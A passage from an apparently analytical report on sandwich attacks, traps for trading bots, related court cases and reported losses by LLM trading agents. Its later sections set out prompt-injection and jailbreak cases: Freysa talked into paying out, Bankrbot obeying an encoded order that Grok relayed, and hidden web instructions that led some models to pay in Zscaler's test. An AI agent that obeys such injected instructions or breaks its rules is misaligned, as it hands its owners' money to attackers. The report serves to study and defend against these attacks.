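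No block builder's blocks contained a clearly disproportionate share of the attacks, although builders were the obvious suspects because they see private trades in full. About 63% of the victims' trades had passed through order-flow auctions, which show a private trade to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately after it. The user receives part of the winning bid, and the rules forbid searchers from trading ahead of the user. Some auctions hide details such as the slippage tolerance, while others show everything to searchers they have approved. If a trader uses two auctions that hide different details, a searcher who watches both can combine what they reveal.

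This evidence is circumstantial, because a trade that passed through an auction may have leaked somewhere else. But many users had nothing to gain from taking the risk of an auction. Heimbach and colleagues could rule out any profitable follow-on trade for 62% of the victims whose attacker bought in the same block, so searchers had no honest reason to bid on those victims' trades.

Private trades also leak when the network discards a block that arrived too late, because anyone can read the transactions in it before they enter a later block. Bots made 2,576 attacks on trades exposed this way. When the trade had appeared only in the discarded block, the median attack earned $37, and bots paid 11% of their profit in fees. When the trade had also reached the public mempool, the median attack earned one cent, and bots paid 76% of their profit in fees. Competition among bots thus moved most of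 the money to those who order transactions, much as Lin and colleagues' auction model predicts.

### Scripts that bots could predict

On Base, Heimbach and colleagues found bots exploiting the regular habits of other automated traders. In February 2025, three wallets bought a different new token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times, spending a similar amount of ether each time. A bot bought each token a block or two before they did and sold it a block or two after. The pattern made the next purchase easy to predict, so the bot didn't need to see the pending trade. The search by Gogol and colleagues covered these weeks but could not have found the attacks, because each one spanned more than one block.

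This is the same weakness that Ye and colleagues demonstrated with their simulated agent, but the bot earned only $206 before fees from 239 attacks. Its victims were also unusual. The wallets that bought the tokens got their money from the same source as the tokens' creators, so someone was apparently running a script that launched tokens and then bought them.

In the spring of 2026, two bots run by the same operator made another 1,448 attacks on Base, earning $941 before fees. About three-quarters of the victims' trades came from seven groups of wallets with linked funding. One group of eight wallets traded the same token every five or six blocks and set the minimum payout to zero, so its trades would go through at any price. That setting removes the main limit on what a sandwich attack can take. The bots matched their victims' fees even when those were irregular, which suggests that they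 could see some pending trades and may not have relied on prediction alone.

Nothing in these records shows whether a language model controlled any of the victims' wallets. A simple timer would produce the same pattern.

### Trades that cross a bridge

Some bridges swap the customer's tokens on arrival, and attackers can see these trades in advance rather than guess at them. The bridge publishes a message on the first blockchain that specifies the pool, the amount and the minimum payout. The swap then takes place on the second blockchain, usually within 35 seconds on deBridge and within 100 seconds on Symbiosis. *The Walls Have Ears* describes bots that read the message and trade before the swap. Private routing on the second blockchain doesn't help, because the details are already public on the first.

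In one case on Ethereum, a bot bought seven blocks ahead of the victim and made a 21.4% return. An ordinary sandwich bot attacked the same trade after it reached the mempool and made 0.8%.

The first version of the study, from November 2025, put the profit from such attacks at $5.27 million in two months on Symbiosis alone, and Ye and colleagues repeat that figure. A revised version covers both bridges from late 2022 to April 2026 and finds only $558,069 in profit from 19,390 suspected attacks. This longer period includes the original two months, so the revised total supersedes the earlier figure.

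Even the lower total may be too high. The detection rule accepts a 10% mismatch between purchase and sale, allows up to 100 blocks between the victim's trade and the sale, and doesn't check whether the trader attacks habitually. The rates of return are spread roughly evenly on either side of zero, as one would expect if many of the matches were coincidences.

### Solana

The largest measured losses by far are on Solana, which has no public mempool. Traders there send transactions to the next few validators due to produce blocks. But until March 2024, Jito, which supplies software to validators, ran a feed that showed searchers many pending trades before they executed. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day just before Jito closed the feed.

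The attacks continued after the feed closed. The Solana Foundation and two large staking pools later withdrew support from validators they believed were helping attackers. The share of attacks in blocks from validators with unusually high attack counts fell from 50% to 2%, but bots still made about 20,000 attacks a day. They also shifted to attacks that spanned more than one block, which made up 96% of attacks by the end of the period.

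The victims in this later period are concentrated among users of a few trading apps, which build and submit transactions for their customers. One of these apps, Axiom, has accounted for more than 37% of victims in every quarter since the spring of 2025. That is 14 to 21 times its share of all swaps, though the multiple is roughly half as large when counting only attacks with a single victim. Nearly all the sandwiched Axiom trades carried a marker meant to prevent front-running, but the marker works on only one of the routes by which a trade can reach a validator.

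The apps may be leaking their customers' trades, or their customers may buy more obscure tokens, which trade in small pools where sandwich attacks are most profitable. Heimbach and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. An LLM agent that trades through such an app would take on the same risk, however good its own decisions were.

### A $1.79 million loss on a $1.44 trade

Dashboards that automatically add up sandwich losses can be badly wrong about obscure tokens. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* is an article posted in March 2026 or later on the forum of Flashbots, which runs a private-routing service. It examines the three most profitable attacks that the analytics site EigenPhi listed over one 30-day period. In one, a user spent $1.44 on a token called NSWP, but the site showed a loss of $1.79 million.

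The token's contract took a 90% fee on every trade. EigenPhi did not account for the fee, so it counted tens of thousands of tokens that the bot never received, and it valued them at an inflated price. After network fees, the bot's profit was about zero, and the user could not have lost more than $1.44. In another of the three cases, the site derived a price of $5 billion per token from a swap of a tiny fraction of one token.

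These three attacks made up $4.70 million of the $4.75 million profit the site showed for the month. Correcting their figures lowers the average profit per attack from about $76 to less than $1, and the average cost to a victim from about $98 to $22. The cost to victims across all trading on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges falls from about $15 to $3.70 per $100,000 traded. Flashbots has a commercial interest in showing that Ethereum is safe to trade on, but anyone can check its corrections against the public ledger.

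Heimbach and colleagues select bots by behaviour but still have to price the tokens, so their filters don't remove this kind of error. The typical Solana attack earned $3.22 before fees, while the average was almost $14, so a minority of very large values accounts for much of the $383 million.

### The claim that agents lose $50 million a quarter

No study appears to have identified which victims of sandwich attacks were LLM agents. A wallet's address doesn't show whether a person, a fixed script or a language model chose the trade. Mao and colleagues call autonomous agents "particularly vulnerable" because they may lack the monitoring and evasive tactics of specialised bots. Alqithami's *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* argues that an agent with consistent habits can become a recurring source of profit for searchers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements.

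BlockEden.xyz's blog post *The $50M Quarterly Tax No One Is Measuring* states that MEV bots take an estimated $50 million or more per quarter from trades that agents manage. The company concedes in the post that no dashboard tracks these losses. It sells blockchain access to developers and uses the post to advertise that service to people building agents.

BlockEden.xyz got the figure by assuming that MEV costs agents 2–4% of what they trade and multiplying this by the agents' share of blockchain trading, which it doesn't state. For the figure to be right, agents would have to trade about $1.25–2.5 billion a quarter, and the post offers no evidence that they do. The post reports more than 120 million agent transactions on one blockchain in the first quarter of 2026, but a transaction count is weak evidence of the value traded. Ye and colleagues cite 140 million agent payments by early 2026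 that totaled only $43 million, or about 31 cents each. Nobody could profitably sandwich a 31-cent trade on Ethereum, and most payments aren't trades.

The assumed rate is even harder to defend. Even 2% is more than 500 times the corrected average cost for Ethereum as a whole. Agents could do worse than average, but to lose 2% they would need slippage tolerances at least that high, and bots would have to take the full amount nearly every time. Yet the same post says agents keep their tolerances tight. In a later example, it assumes an institution's agent loses 0.25% per trade. At that rate, agents would lose about $3–6 million a quarter on the same trading volume.

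BlockEden.xyz's only supporting data is a correlation. Weekly transactions by agents on Virtuals, a platform for launching them, rose from about 5,000 to 25,000, while MEV in related pools rose by more than 40%. But MEV includes ordinary arbitrage, which tends to increase with any kind of trading, and the post doesn't show that the agents lost money.

Reliably estimating how much agents lose to sandwich attacks would require a list of the wallets they control, which providers such as Coinbase and Circle are well placed to compile. Researchers could then compare agents' losses with other traders' losses on swaps of similar size, in the same pools and by the same route. Without that comparison, a high loss rate might only reflect small pools, loose slippage tolerances or public routing, which also cost human traders money.

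## Trading bots that were trapped by other bots

Bots that profit from other traders also lose money to traps, because they pursue almost any trade that looks profitable and keep large sums ready to trade. None of the known victims ran on a language model, but they are the closest precedent for LLM trading agents because they found trades and signed transactions without a person approving each one.

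### How jaredfromsubway.eth lost $7.5 million

The bot known as jaredfromsubway.eth has run on Ethereum since early 2023 and made most of the private sandwich attacks that Mancino and Rezzoli found. *The Predator Becomes the Prey*, a post-mortem by the blockchain security company Blockaid, attributes an estimated 70% of all sandwich attacks on Ethereum to it. On 20 June 2026, the bot lost about $7.5 million in a single transaction to someone who had built a fake market for it.

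The attacker created imitations of two dollar tokens, USDC and USDT, and of WETH, a form of ether that contracts can handle like any other token. The attacker then set up pools for trading the imitations and stocked them so that prices differed between pools, which looked like an arbitrage opportunity. The preparation took several weeks, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* reports 131 bait tokens, 66 of which the attacker used in the final theft.

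The bot first took the bait about 21 hours before the theft, based on the block numbers that CertiK gives. To trade, it had to approve the attacker's contracts to take some of its real tokens. In the small early trades, the contracts took exactly what the bot had approved, so no permission was left over. The bot also made real profits, including about $2 on a trade of about 0.6 WETH (roughly $1,000) that Blockaid describes.

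About 54 minutes before the theft, the attacker changed the contracts so that they no longer took the tokens the bot had approved, which left the approvals open. The bot still received a small profit on each trade. CertiK found that it never checked whether a contract had used its approval and never cancelled what remained. Meanwhile, approvals rose from about 0.007 WETH ($12) per contract to about 92 WETH ($160,000). Blockaid counted 423 approvals in 42 transactions, the last of them about six blocks before the theft.

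The attacker then used the open approvals to move 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and about 2 million USDT out of the bot's contract. The bot could not block these transfers because it had already authorised them. According to The Block's summary of a forensic report by the pseudonymous developer banteg, the bot had left 16 approvals open at once, each limited to about 92.16 WETH, and together they account for the entire WETH loss.

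Nobody has recovered the money. The attacker's identity is unknown, so there is no way to tell how much of the trap was automated. A person probably planned it and chose when to change the contracts, while the contracts interacted with the bot automatically.

Some reports put the loss at $15 million, a figure that comes from an X account that used the bot's name and offered a $1 million reward for the return of the funds. The Block could find no link between the account and the bot. The account had changed its username eight times and had a history of promoting tokens. A representative of the bot said in 2023 that the bot had no public social media accounts. No security firm has traced a loss of more than about $7.5 million.

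### The checks that the bot left out

Blockaid explains the missing safeguards by saying that "speed is the entire edge" for such a bot. Several searchers usually pursue the same price gap, and one that waits for a separate check on the trade will often lose it to one that doesn't. The bot's wallet therefore signed each trade in the same automated loop that found it.

But some of the precautions that would have prevented the loss take almost no time. CertiK's account suggests that the bot could have avoided the trap just by cancelling any leftover approval at the end of each trade, within the same transaction. This costs a little more gas, which leaves the searcher less to bid to a block builder for a place in the block.

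A list of approved tokens would also have worked, and a program can check an address against one almost instantly. Blockaid notes that a firm with a carefully chosen list is harder to bait than a bot that trades anything that looks profitable. But this bot would have lost business by using a list, and much of its income may have depended on trading anything.

Checking only that WETH was the genuine token might not have been enough. Blockaid describes the bait tokens as impostors with names such as "Wrapped Ether", whereas CertiK describes them as wrappers, tokens supposedly backed one-for-one by real WETH or USDC held in a contract. Genuine wrappers also have their own addresses, so an unfamiliar address would not have proved that a token was bait.

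The slowest option is to send every unfamiliar contract to an outside service for screening before signing. Blockaid sells such a service and says its service would have stopped the bot before the first dangerous approval. That is true only if Blockaid flagged the contracts before the attacker began leaving approvals open in the final hour. The post-mortem shows only that Blockaid flagged them before the theft.

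Neither company measured how much any of these checks would have slowed the bot or reduced its income, and the bot's operator has made no verified statement. Competition for speed is a plausible reason to leave out a slow check but a weaker reason to leave out a fast one. An oversight would explain the facts equally well.

CertiK notes that MEV bots simulate pending trades before acting on them. That would not have helped much here, because a simulation of the bait trades would have correctly predicted a profit. The danger was what the approval allowed somebody to do later. The bot also seems to have had no sensible limit on how much it would put up for a tiny gain. The Block reports that in May 2026 the bot committed more than $1.14 million in WETH to get ahead of a swap worth a few dollars by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

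### From traps for people to traps for bots

The first bait contracts targeted people. The contracts seemed to contain a programming mistake, but anyone who tried to exploit it had to send in some ether first, which a hidden feature of the contract then kept. The trap only worked on people who could read code and were willing to take money from a stranger's faulty contract. In *The Art of the Scam* (2019), Christof Ferreira Torres, Mathis Steichen and Radu State searched more than two million contracts and found 690 of these traps, with 240 victims and a little over $90,000 in profit for their creators.

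Some bots make money by copying other people's profitable transactions before they go through. *Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (2020), an essay by Dan Robinson and Georgios Konstantopoulos, describes an attempt to rescue funds from a vulnerable contract. A bot spotted the rescue transaction in the mempool, where pending transactions are held, then copied it and took the funds first. *The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026), a survey of MEV research, explains that such bots can copy any profitable transaction, even one that fits no known pattern. Thieves can lose money to them too, as in September 2026, when a bot intercepted $7.7 million from an attacker.

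A bot that copies any profitable transaction is also easy to bait, because an attacker can show it one that is profitable only until the bot copies it. In *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025) looked for such attacks in about 65.8 million Ethereum transactions sent to 6,554 MEV bot contracts between January 2021 and May 2025. They found 164,404 candidates in which an unfamiliar contract called the bot, and tokens then left the bot's account or the bot approved someone to take them. They narrowed these to 104 by looking for a specific kind of suspicious call, and confirmed all 104 by hand.

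The 104 attacks hit 36 bot contracts and took about $2.76 million. Of these attacks, 101 used bait tokens and three used bait pools. The largest took $636,000, almost a quarter of the total, and the rest averaged about $21,000. Only three of the 104 attacks had been public knowledge, so news reports are a poor guide to how often bots fall into traps.

All of these attacks got around the same safeguard. The victims' contracts accepted calls only in transactions started by an approved account, normally the searcher's own. But when a searcher's bot trades a bait token, the token's code runs as part of the searcher's transaction. That code can then call the bot's contract and transfer out its assets, because the call is in a transaction the approved account started. Prompt injection of an LLM agent relies on a similar confusion about who gave an instruction.

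Searchers can defend themselves by refusing to trade tokens with non-standard code. Yang and colleagues also describe one attack, separate from the 104, that gets around this defence. It exploited the refund that a searcher pays the user in an order-flow auction. The traded tokens were ordinary, but the attacker had named a malicious contract as the refund address. When the bot paid the refund, the contract briefly received control and took the bot's tokens.

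The count of 104 attacks is certainly too low, because the researchers looked for one pattern and did not try to find every attack. Their method would also have missed the jaredfromsubway.eth theft, because the transaction that took the money never called the bot's contract. That theft alone took 2.7 times as much as the 104 attacks combined.

Keeping the code secret did not protect the victims. All 36 had withheld their source code, and 14 had compiled code that was hard to follow, either by design or because it had been made efficient. Yang and colleagues built a tool to analyse such code and ran it on all 6,554 contracts. It flagged 1,046 as vulnerable and produced a working theft for 394 of them on a private copy of the blockchain. For 141 of those 394, the attacker would first have to lure the searcher into starting the transaction.

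The study estimates the potential loss from these 394 contracts at $10.6 million, based on the highest balance each contract ever held. Based on balances on 5 June 2025, the loss would have been about $566,000. Both figures cover only seven major tokens.

### The Peraire-Bueno case

The largest of these losses led to a criminal trial. In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from three traders' MEV bots in about 12 seconds. They used bait transactions and exploited the system that passes blocks from builders to validators.

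Most Ethereum validators get their blocks through a program called MEV-Boost. A builder sends a finished block to a relay, which shows the validator only a summary called the header. The relay releases the full contents after the validator signs the header. Without this arrangement, a dishonest validator could read the searchers' trades and rearrange them for its own benefit.

The brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited for the network to pick one to publish a block, according to *Court dispatch*, DL News' report from a hearing in early 2026. They then submitted transactions that appeared to buy thinly traded tokens. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports eight of these bait transactions. The bots tried to sandwich the purchases by buying the same tokens first.

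The brothers' validator then signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. Once the brothers could see the bots' trades, they changed the block to sell the tokens to the bots instead of buying. The bots had spent about $25 million on tokens they could no longer sell for anything close to that. Prosecutors showed the jury one trade in which a bot swapped $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

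A searcher normally attaches conditions to a sandwich attack so that the first purchase goes through only if the rest of the bundle does. The relay was supposed to keep the bundle intact, and the bots' owners had no protection once the relay failed. Flashbots, which created MEV-Boost, released a fix within 24 hours.

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related offences, in the first federal case of its kind. The trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* quotes a note in which the jurors told the judge that some of them had cried and many had not slept.

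The brothers then asked Judge Jessica Clarke to acquit them without a second trial. At the hearing, the two sides disagreed about whether a proposed transaction amounts to a promise. The prosecution argued that the brothers deceived the bots by turning a purchase into a sale, and that the invalid signature was a further deception. The bots' owners had testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would follow. The defence replied that a pending transaction is not a promise about what else will be in the block or in what order.

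The prosecution and defence also disagreed about whether Ethereum had any rules to break. The network fined the brothers' validator for its invalid signature, and Clarke asked whether that penalty worked like a rule. The defence called it only a "disincentive". The prosecution pointed out that, according to its specifications, MEV-Boost is designed to stop validators from modifying blocks.

### What the judge decided

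On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could affect what its recipient does. Chowdhary reports that the false header fields did not qualify because they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient." The relay's failure to check the fields made the scheme possible, but in Clarke's analysis it also meant that the scheme was not fraud.

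Clarke found no misrepresentation in the bait transactions either. According to Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, she wrote that the scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost, but Ethereum is "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The brothers had not traded on a regulated market whose rules forbade such conduct.

The decision concerns only whether the evidence at trial could support these charges. Clarke wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes," according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, since it comes from a trial court, and it doesn't prevent the bots' owners from suing.

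The acquittal is nevertheless final for the brothers. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has failed to agree.

Clarke compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who in 2022 used a flaw in Mango Markets, a DeFi lender, to borrow millions of dollars against nearly worthless collateral. A jury convicted Eisenberg, but a judge overturned the verdict in 2025, partly because Mango had no terms prohibiting what he did. Prosecutors have appealed, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They can do so because a higher court could simply restore the jury's verdict. If prosecutors win, the appeal court's reasoning could narrow the defence that helped the Peraire-Buenos.

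Even the Eisenberg decision did not treat everything that software permits as lawful. Law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market, regardless of Mango's lack of rules.

Clarke's reasoning would probably help someone less if they deceived an LLM trading agent with false statements. If an agent sells because an attacker published a false report, the report has changed the recipient's behaviour, which the zeros in the header did not do. The same might be true of the jaredfromsubway.eth trap, if the bot relied on a false token name. A court would still have to decide whether misleading a program counts as misleading its owner, and nobody appears to have tested that question with an LLM agent.

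### The Norwegian robot case

Norway's courts had faced a similar question more than a decade earlier, in a case about trading on an ordinary stock exchange. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two day traders who did not know each other found the same weakness in a trading program run by Timber Hill, a unit of Interactive Brokers. The program was a market maker, so it constantly offered to buy shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one. After every trade in certain thinly traded shares, it moved both prices by an amount that did not depend on the trade's size.

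The judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, Høyesterett (2012), describes how the traders exploited the fact that a small purchase raised the program's prices as much as a large one. A trader first bought a large block of shares at the program's normal price, then made a series of small purchases to raise the price. Once the program's buying price was high enough, the trader sold all the shares back to it. The sequence took a few minutes, and the traders also did it in reverse, starting with a sale.

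The traders together earned about 400,000 kroner before fees (roughly $75,000 at the time) in 72 such episodes, though they sometimes lost money. They placed the orders themselves, so this is a case of people exploiting a bot, but a program could have followed the same steps.

A district court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them the next year, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. The traders argued that they had given nobody false information and had helped the market by driving out an inefficient participant.

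The court found that the traders' small purchases sent misleading signals about demand, because they were meant to move the program's prices. Two experts had testified that a rational observer who saw the pattern repeated would understand what was happening, but the court thought this would take a trained eye. All five judges agreed that the traders' conduct fell within the law's wording on market manipulation, according to *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), a presentation by the prosecutor in the case.

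Three of the five still voted to acquit. They relied on a general principle of Norwegian law that lets a court decline to punish conduct that fits the wording of an offence but is not wrongful enough to deserve punishment. Knudsen says they weighed the potential for harm, among other factors. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* adds that the court considered that the men had acted with full transparency. Knudsen warns that the decision does not make it lawful to manipulate a market whenever the other party is a robot, since the majority had doubts and regulators might still be able to take away the profits.

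The two acquittals therefore rest on different grounds. The Norwegian judges found that the traders had sent misleading signals but did not deserve punishment, whereas Clarke found no misrepresentation that could support a fraud charge. Neither court held that a program's owner must bear every loss from its predictable behaviour. A larger scheme, or one aimed at many customers' agents, could lead to a different result in either country.

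### What carries over to LLM agents

An LLM trading agent told to find profitable trades can be baited in the same way. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's code or instructions, because they can learn what it accepts by making a few cheap offers. The small early wins that drew in jaredfromsubway.eth could work even better on an agent with a memory. If its notes record twenty successful trades with a token, the model has what looks like good evidence that the token is safe.

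Open approvals are just as dangerous for an LLM agent with a blockchain wallet. A limit on the size of each trade would not have prevented jaredfromsubway.eth's loss, which came from many approvals that were each within a limit. An owner gets better protection from software that cancels unused approvals after every trade and counts any open ones towards a total spending cap. Agents that trade through an ordinary brokerage or exchange account don't grant such approvals, so they don't face this risk.

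LLM agents mostly don't face the same pressure for speed. A language model is far too slow to beat searchers to a price gap, so its owner loses little by adding a check that takes another second. This slowness also makes some bait easier to recognise. Faster bots would normally close a real gap between two pools within a block or two, so a gap that is still there when the model has finished reasoning is a warning sign. An attacker would probably do better to offer an LLM agent something that searchers ignore, such as a new token with an attractive story.

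Someone spent weeks on a trap for jaredfromsubway.eth because it held millions of dollars in one place. Few customers' agents individually hold enough to justify that effort, but a trap that worked on thousands of agents with the same model and similar instructions might be worth building.

A language model can also read text, so it might detect that a token called Wrapped Ether has the wrong address, or find a public warning about the contract. A rule-based bot would do neither unless its programmer had planned for it. But the token's creator writes much of what the model would read about the token, and can use that text to make the token seem safe or to give the model instructions.

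## Reported cases of LLM agents losing money

Published reports describe only a handful of cases in which an LLM agent lost money. The evidence comes mostly from operators' statements, news stories and two incident databases that summarise them. The reported amounts are usually more reliable than the causes, because the blockchain records what an agent sent but not why.

### A game built to be beaten

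In November 2024, the makers of an LLM agent called Freysa put it in charge of a pot of ether and invited the public to talk it into paying out. They had instructed it never to transfer the money, according to The Decoder. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that the first message cost $10, that the price rose 0.78% with each message, and that 70% of the fees went into the pot. After 482 messages, a player called p0pular.eth won $47,316. The player convinced the model that its payout function was for receiving money, then offered a donation, and the model called the function.

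The evidence for the payout is good, because the game ran on a public blockchain and its makers announced the result. But Freysa did not trade, the players had paid for most of the prize, and the winner was a person in an open contest. The game mainly demonstrates that enough attempts can get a model to break a rule that exists only in its instructions.

The fees also made these attempts expensive. At the stated rate of increase, the 482nd message cost about $420. By contrast, someone who targets a trading agent through social media posts or token descriptions can try again for almost nothing.

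### Orders from inside AIXBT's dashboard

AIXBT is an automated market commentator on Virtuals, a platform for launching agents. At about 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025, an intruder got into its operators' control dashboard and queued two prompts telling it to transfer funds out. The agent sent 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*.

The entry describes the attack as "reported" and "alleged", and it doesn't identify the attacker or suggest that it was a program. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked*, from a monitor with AI-generated summaries, adds that the operators changed their keys and improved their security. It places the money in a "simulation wallet", which could suggest that the money was simulated, while the AI Incident Database calls it a "simulacrum wallet". Both treat the loss of the money as real, and neither mentions any of it being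 recovered.

This theft is close to the boundary between exploiting an agent and breaking into an account, but it is better classed as a break-in. The intruder needed the agent to be running to carry out the queued orders, but ordinary payment software with the same dashboard would have sent the money too. Training the model to resist injected instructions would probably not have prevented the theft, because the orders came through the channel the agent was supposed to obey. A spending limit that nobody could change from the dashboard would have reduced the loss.

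### When Bankrbot took an order from Grok

Grok, a chatbot from the AI company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it on the social network X. Bankrbot, an agent from the company Bankr, carries out crypto transfers and trades that people request in ordinary language, including in X posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

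On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the attack. The wallet had received a membership token that reportedly gave it wider transfer rights within Bankr's system. The attacker then posted an encoded message on X. Grok decoded it and publicly replied with the result, an order for Bankrbot to send the tokens. Bankrbot accepted the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and made the transfer.

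Grok responded to a stranger's puzzle roughly as it would to anyone's, and Bankrbot obeyed the reply because it came from the account that controlled the wallet. The theft worked because Bankrbot treated anything Grok wrote in public as an intended instruction, even when a stranger had chosen the words. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one language model could not pass injected instructions to another. The company lost the rule when it rewrote the agent. It has since added a stricter block and a switch that lets account owners disable orders from X replies.

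Estimates of the tokens' value at the time range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* uses the lower figure in its headline but reports a value of about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The attacker quickly sold the tokens. Bankr says 80% of the funds came back, which would leave a loss of $30,000 to $40,000.

Bankr and the token's holders describe the return differently. 0xDeployer said the DRB community would discuss what to do with the remaining 20%, and CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker was keeping some of the tokens as an informal reward for finding the flaw. A group called the DRB Task Force calls it outright theft and says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* leaves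 out the return, so a total based on the OECD's database would overstate the loss.

This is the best documented of the cases. The transfer is public, the company that ran the agent issued a statement, and the case has an entry in a second database, the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1556*). The weakest part of the record is the encoded message, which the attacker deleted and CryptoSlate could not examine. Bankrbot signed and sent the transfer, but some retellings get this wrong. Spark's *AI Wallets Under Attack* (2026), an article by a company that sells wallet technology, describes Grok making the transfer through its own connection to the blockchain.

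The exchange between Grok and Bankrbot needed no human approval, but a person appears to have planned the attack and written the message. Grok only relayed the message and gained nothing. The case is good evidence that one AI system can pass an attack on to another, but it isn't an example of one program exploiting another.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

Lobstar Wilde was an autonomous trading agent with a wallet and an X account. Its creator, the OpenAI engineer Nik Pash, gave it the goal of turning $50,000 into $1 million. The agent also gave tokens to people who wrote to it. On the weekend of 21–22 February 2026, an X user asked it for 4 SOL (Solana's currency), worth about $310, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent the user 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, 5% of the total supply.

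In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) traced the agent's mistake to a crash. The model provider had rejected a request because a tool's name was more than 200 characters long. Pash could not clear the error, so he started a new session, which erased the earlier conversation. SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings* reports that the agent still had its identity files and long-term notes, so it remembered that it bought tokens and sent them to people. But it no longer remembered that it already held 52 million tokens from an earlier allocation. It bought a small amount for the gift, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

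BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports both this explanation and another, that the agent misplaced a decimal point and sent 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439. Pash's account is more convincing because he could see the agent's files and error messages, and because it explains why the agent sent exactly its full balance. But he is the only witness, and *AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* notes that some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. The token's price rose after the news, though that would also happen if the mistake was genuine. Nobody has published evidence that Pash staged it.

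The tokens had a headline value of $441,000, but the recipient sold them for only about $40,000 because the market for them was small. Pash's agent would have had the same problem selling them.

The request for help was for $310, though it may have been a joke or a lie. The rest of the loss came from the agent's own error, which the person who benefited had not caused. A limit on the size of each transfer would have stopped the payment. Coinbase had launched wallets with such limits less than two weeks earlier, but BlockEden.xyz notes that Pash had built his own setup.

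### Web pages that ask agents to pay

Security researchers have also found hostile material left for any agent to come across. It shows what attackers are attempting, but researchers have rarely confirmed a victim.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns of this kind in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The first used a website that posed as documentation for a piece of programming software. The attacker had filled the site with search terms to make it rank highly, and had added hidden instructions that an agent could read but human visitors could not see. The instructions presented a payment of about $3 as a routine step in fixing a programming error. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ETH, and would receive a worthless software key. The attacker also tried to sell the key to human visitors.

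Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each of which led to a similar website. One repository is named as a tool for digital-asset arbitrage, so the attacker may have meant to target trading agents or their developers. The others are named for uses such as restaurant bookings, visas and sneaker sales.

To find out whether the trick worked, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments in a test environment with no real money. The company ran it with 26 models, and four of them paid. Two were Llama models from Meta, and the others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler set no spending limit and told the agent to work independently, in order to measure the greatest possible exposure. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it tested each model, so the result doesn't show how often a vulnerable model would pay.

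The attacker's Ethereum address had received money, but only in amounts larger than the site requested. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* also reports that none of the payments matched the requested amount. Zscaler thinks the payments may have come from earlier scams. There is therefore no confirmed case of an agent paying in ether. However, a search of the address would not reveal card payments, because they don't appear on the blockchain.

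OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* says the campaigns caused financial losses and classifies the harm as "realized, not just potential". The entry is AI-generated, and Zscaler's findings don't support its claim of losses. Zscaler found hostile websites, but the only payments it reported were made in a test with no real money.

Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have asked for very little to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. If so, a limit on each payment offers little protection against such attacks, though it keeps each loss small. The attacker would need about 58,000 payments of $3 to match the $174,000 that left Grok's wallet in one transfer. A list of approved recipients would be more useful than a limit, because the attacker's address would not be on it.

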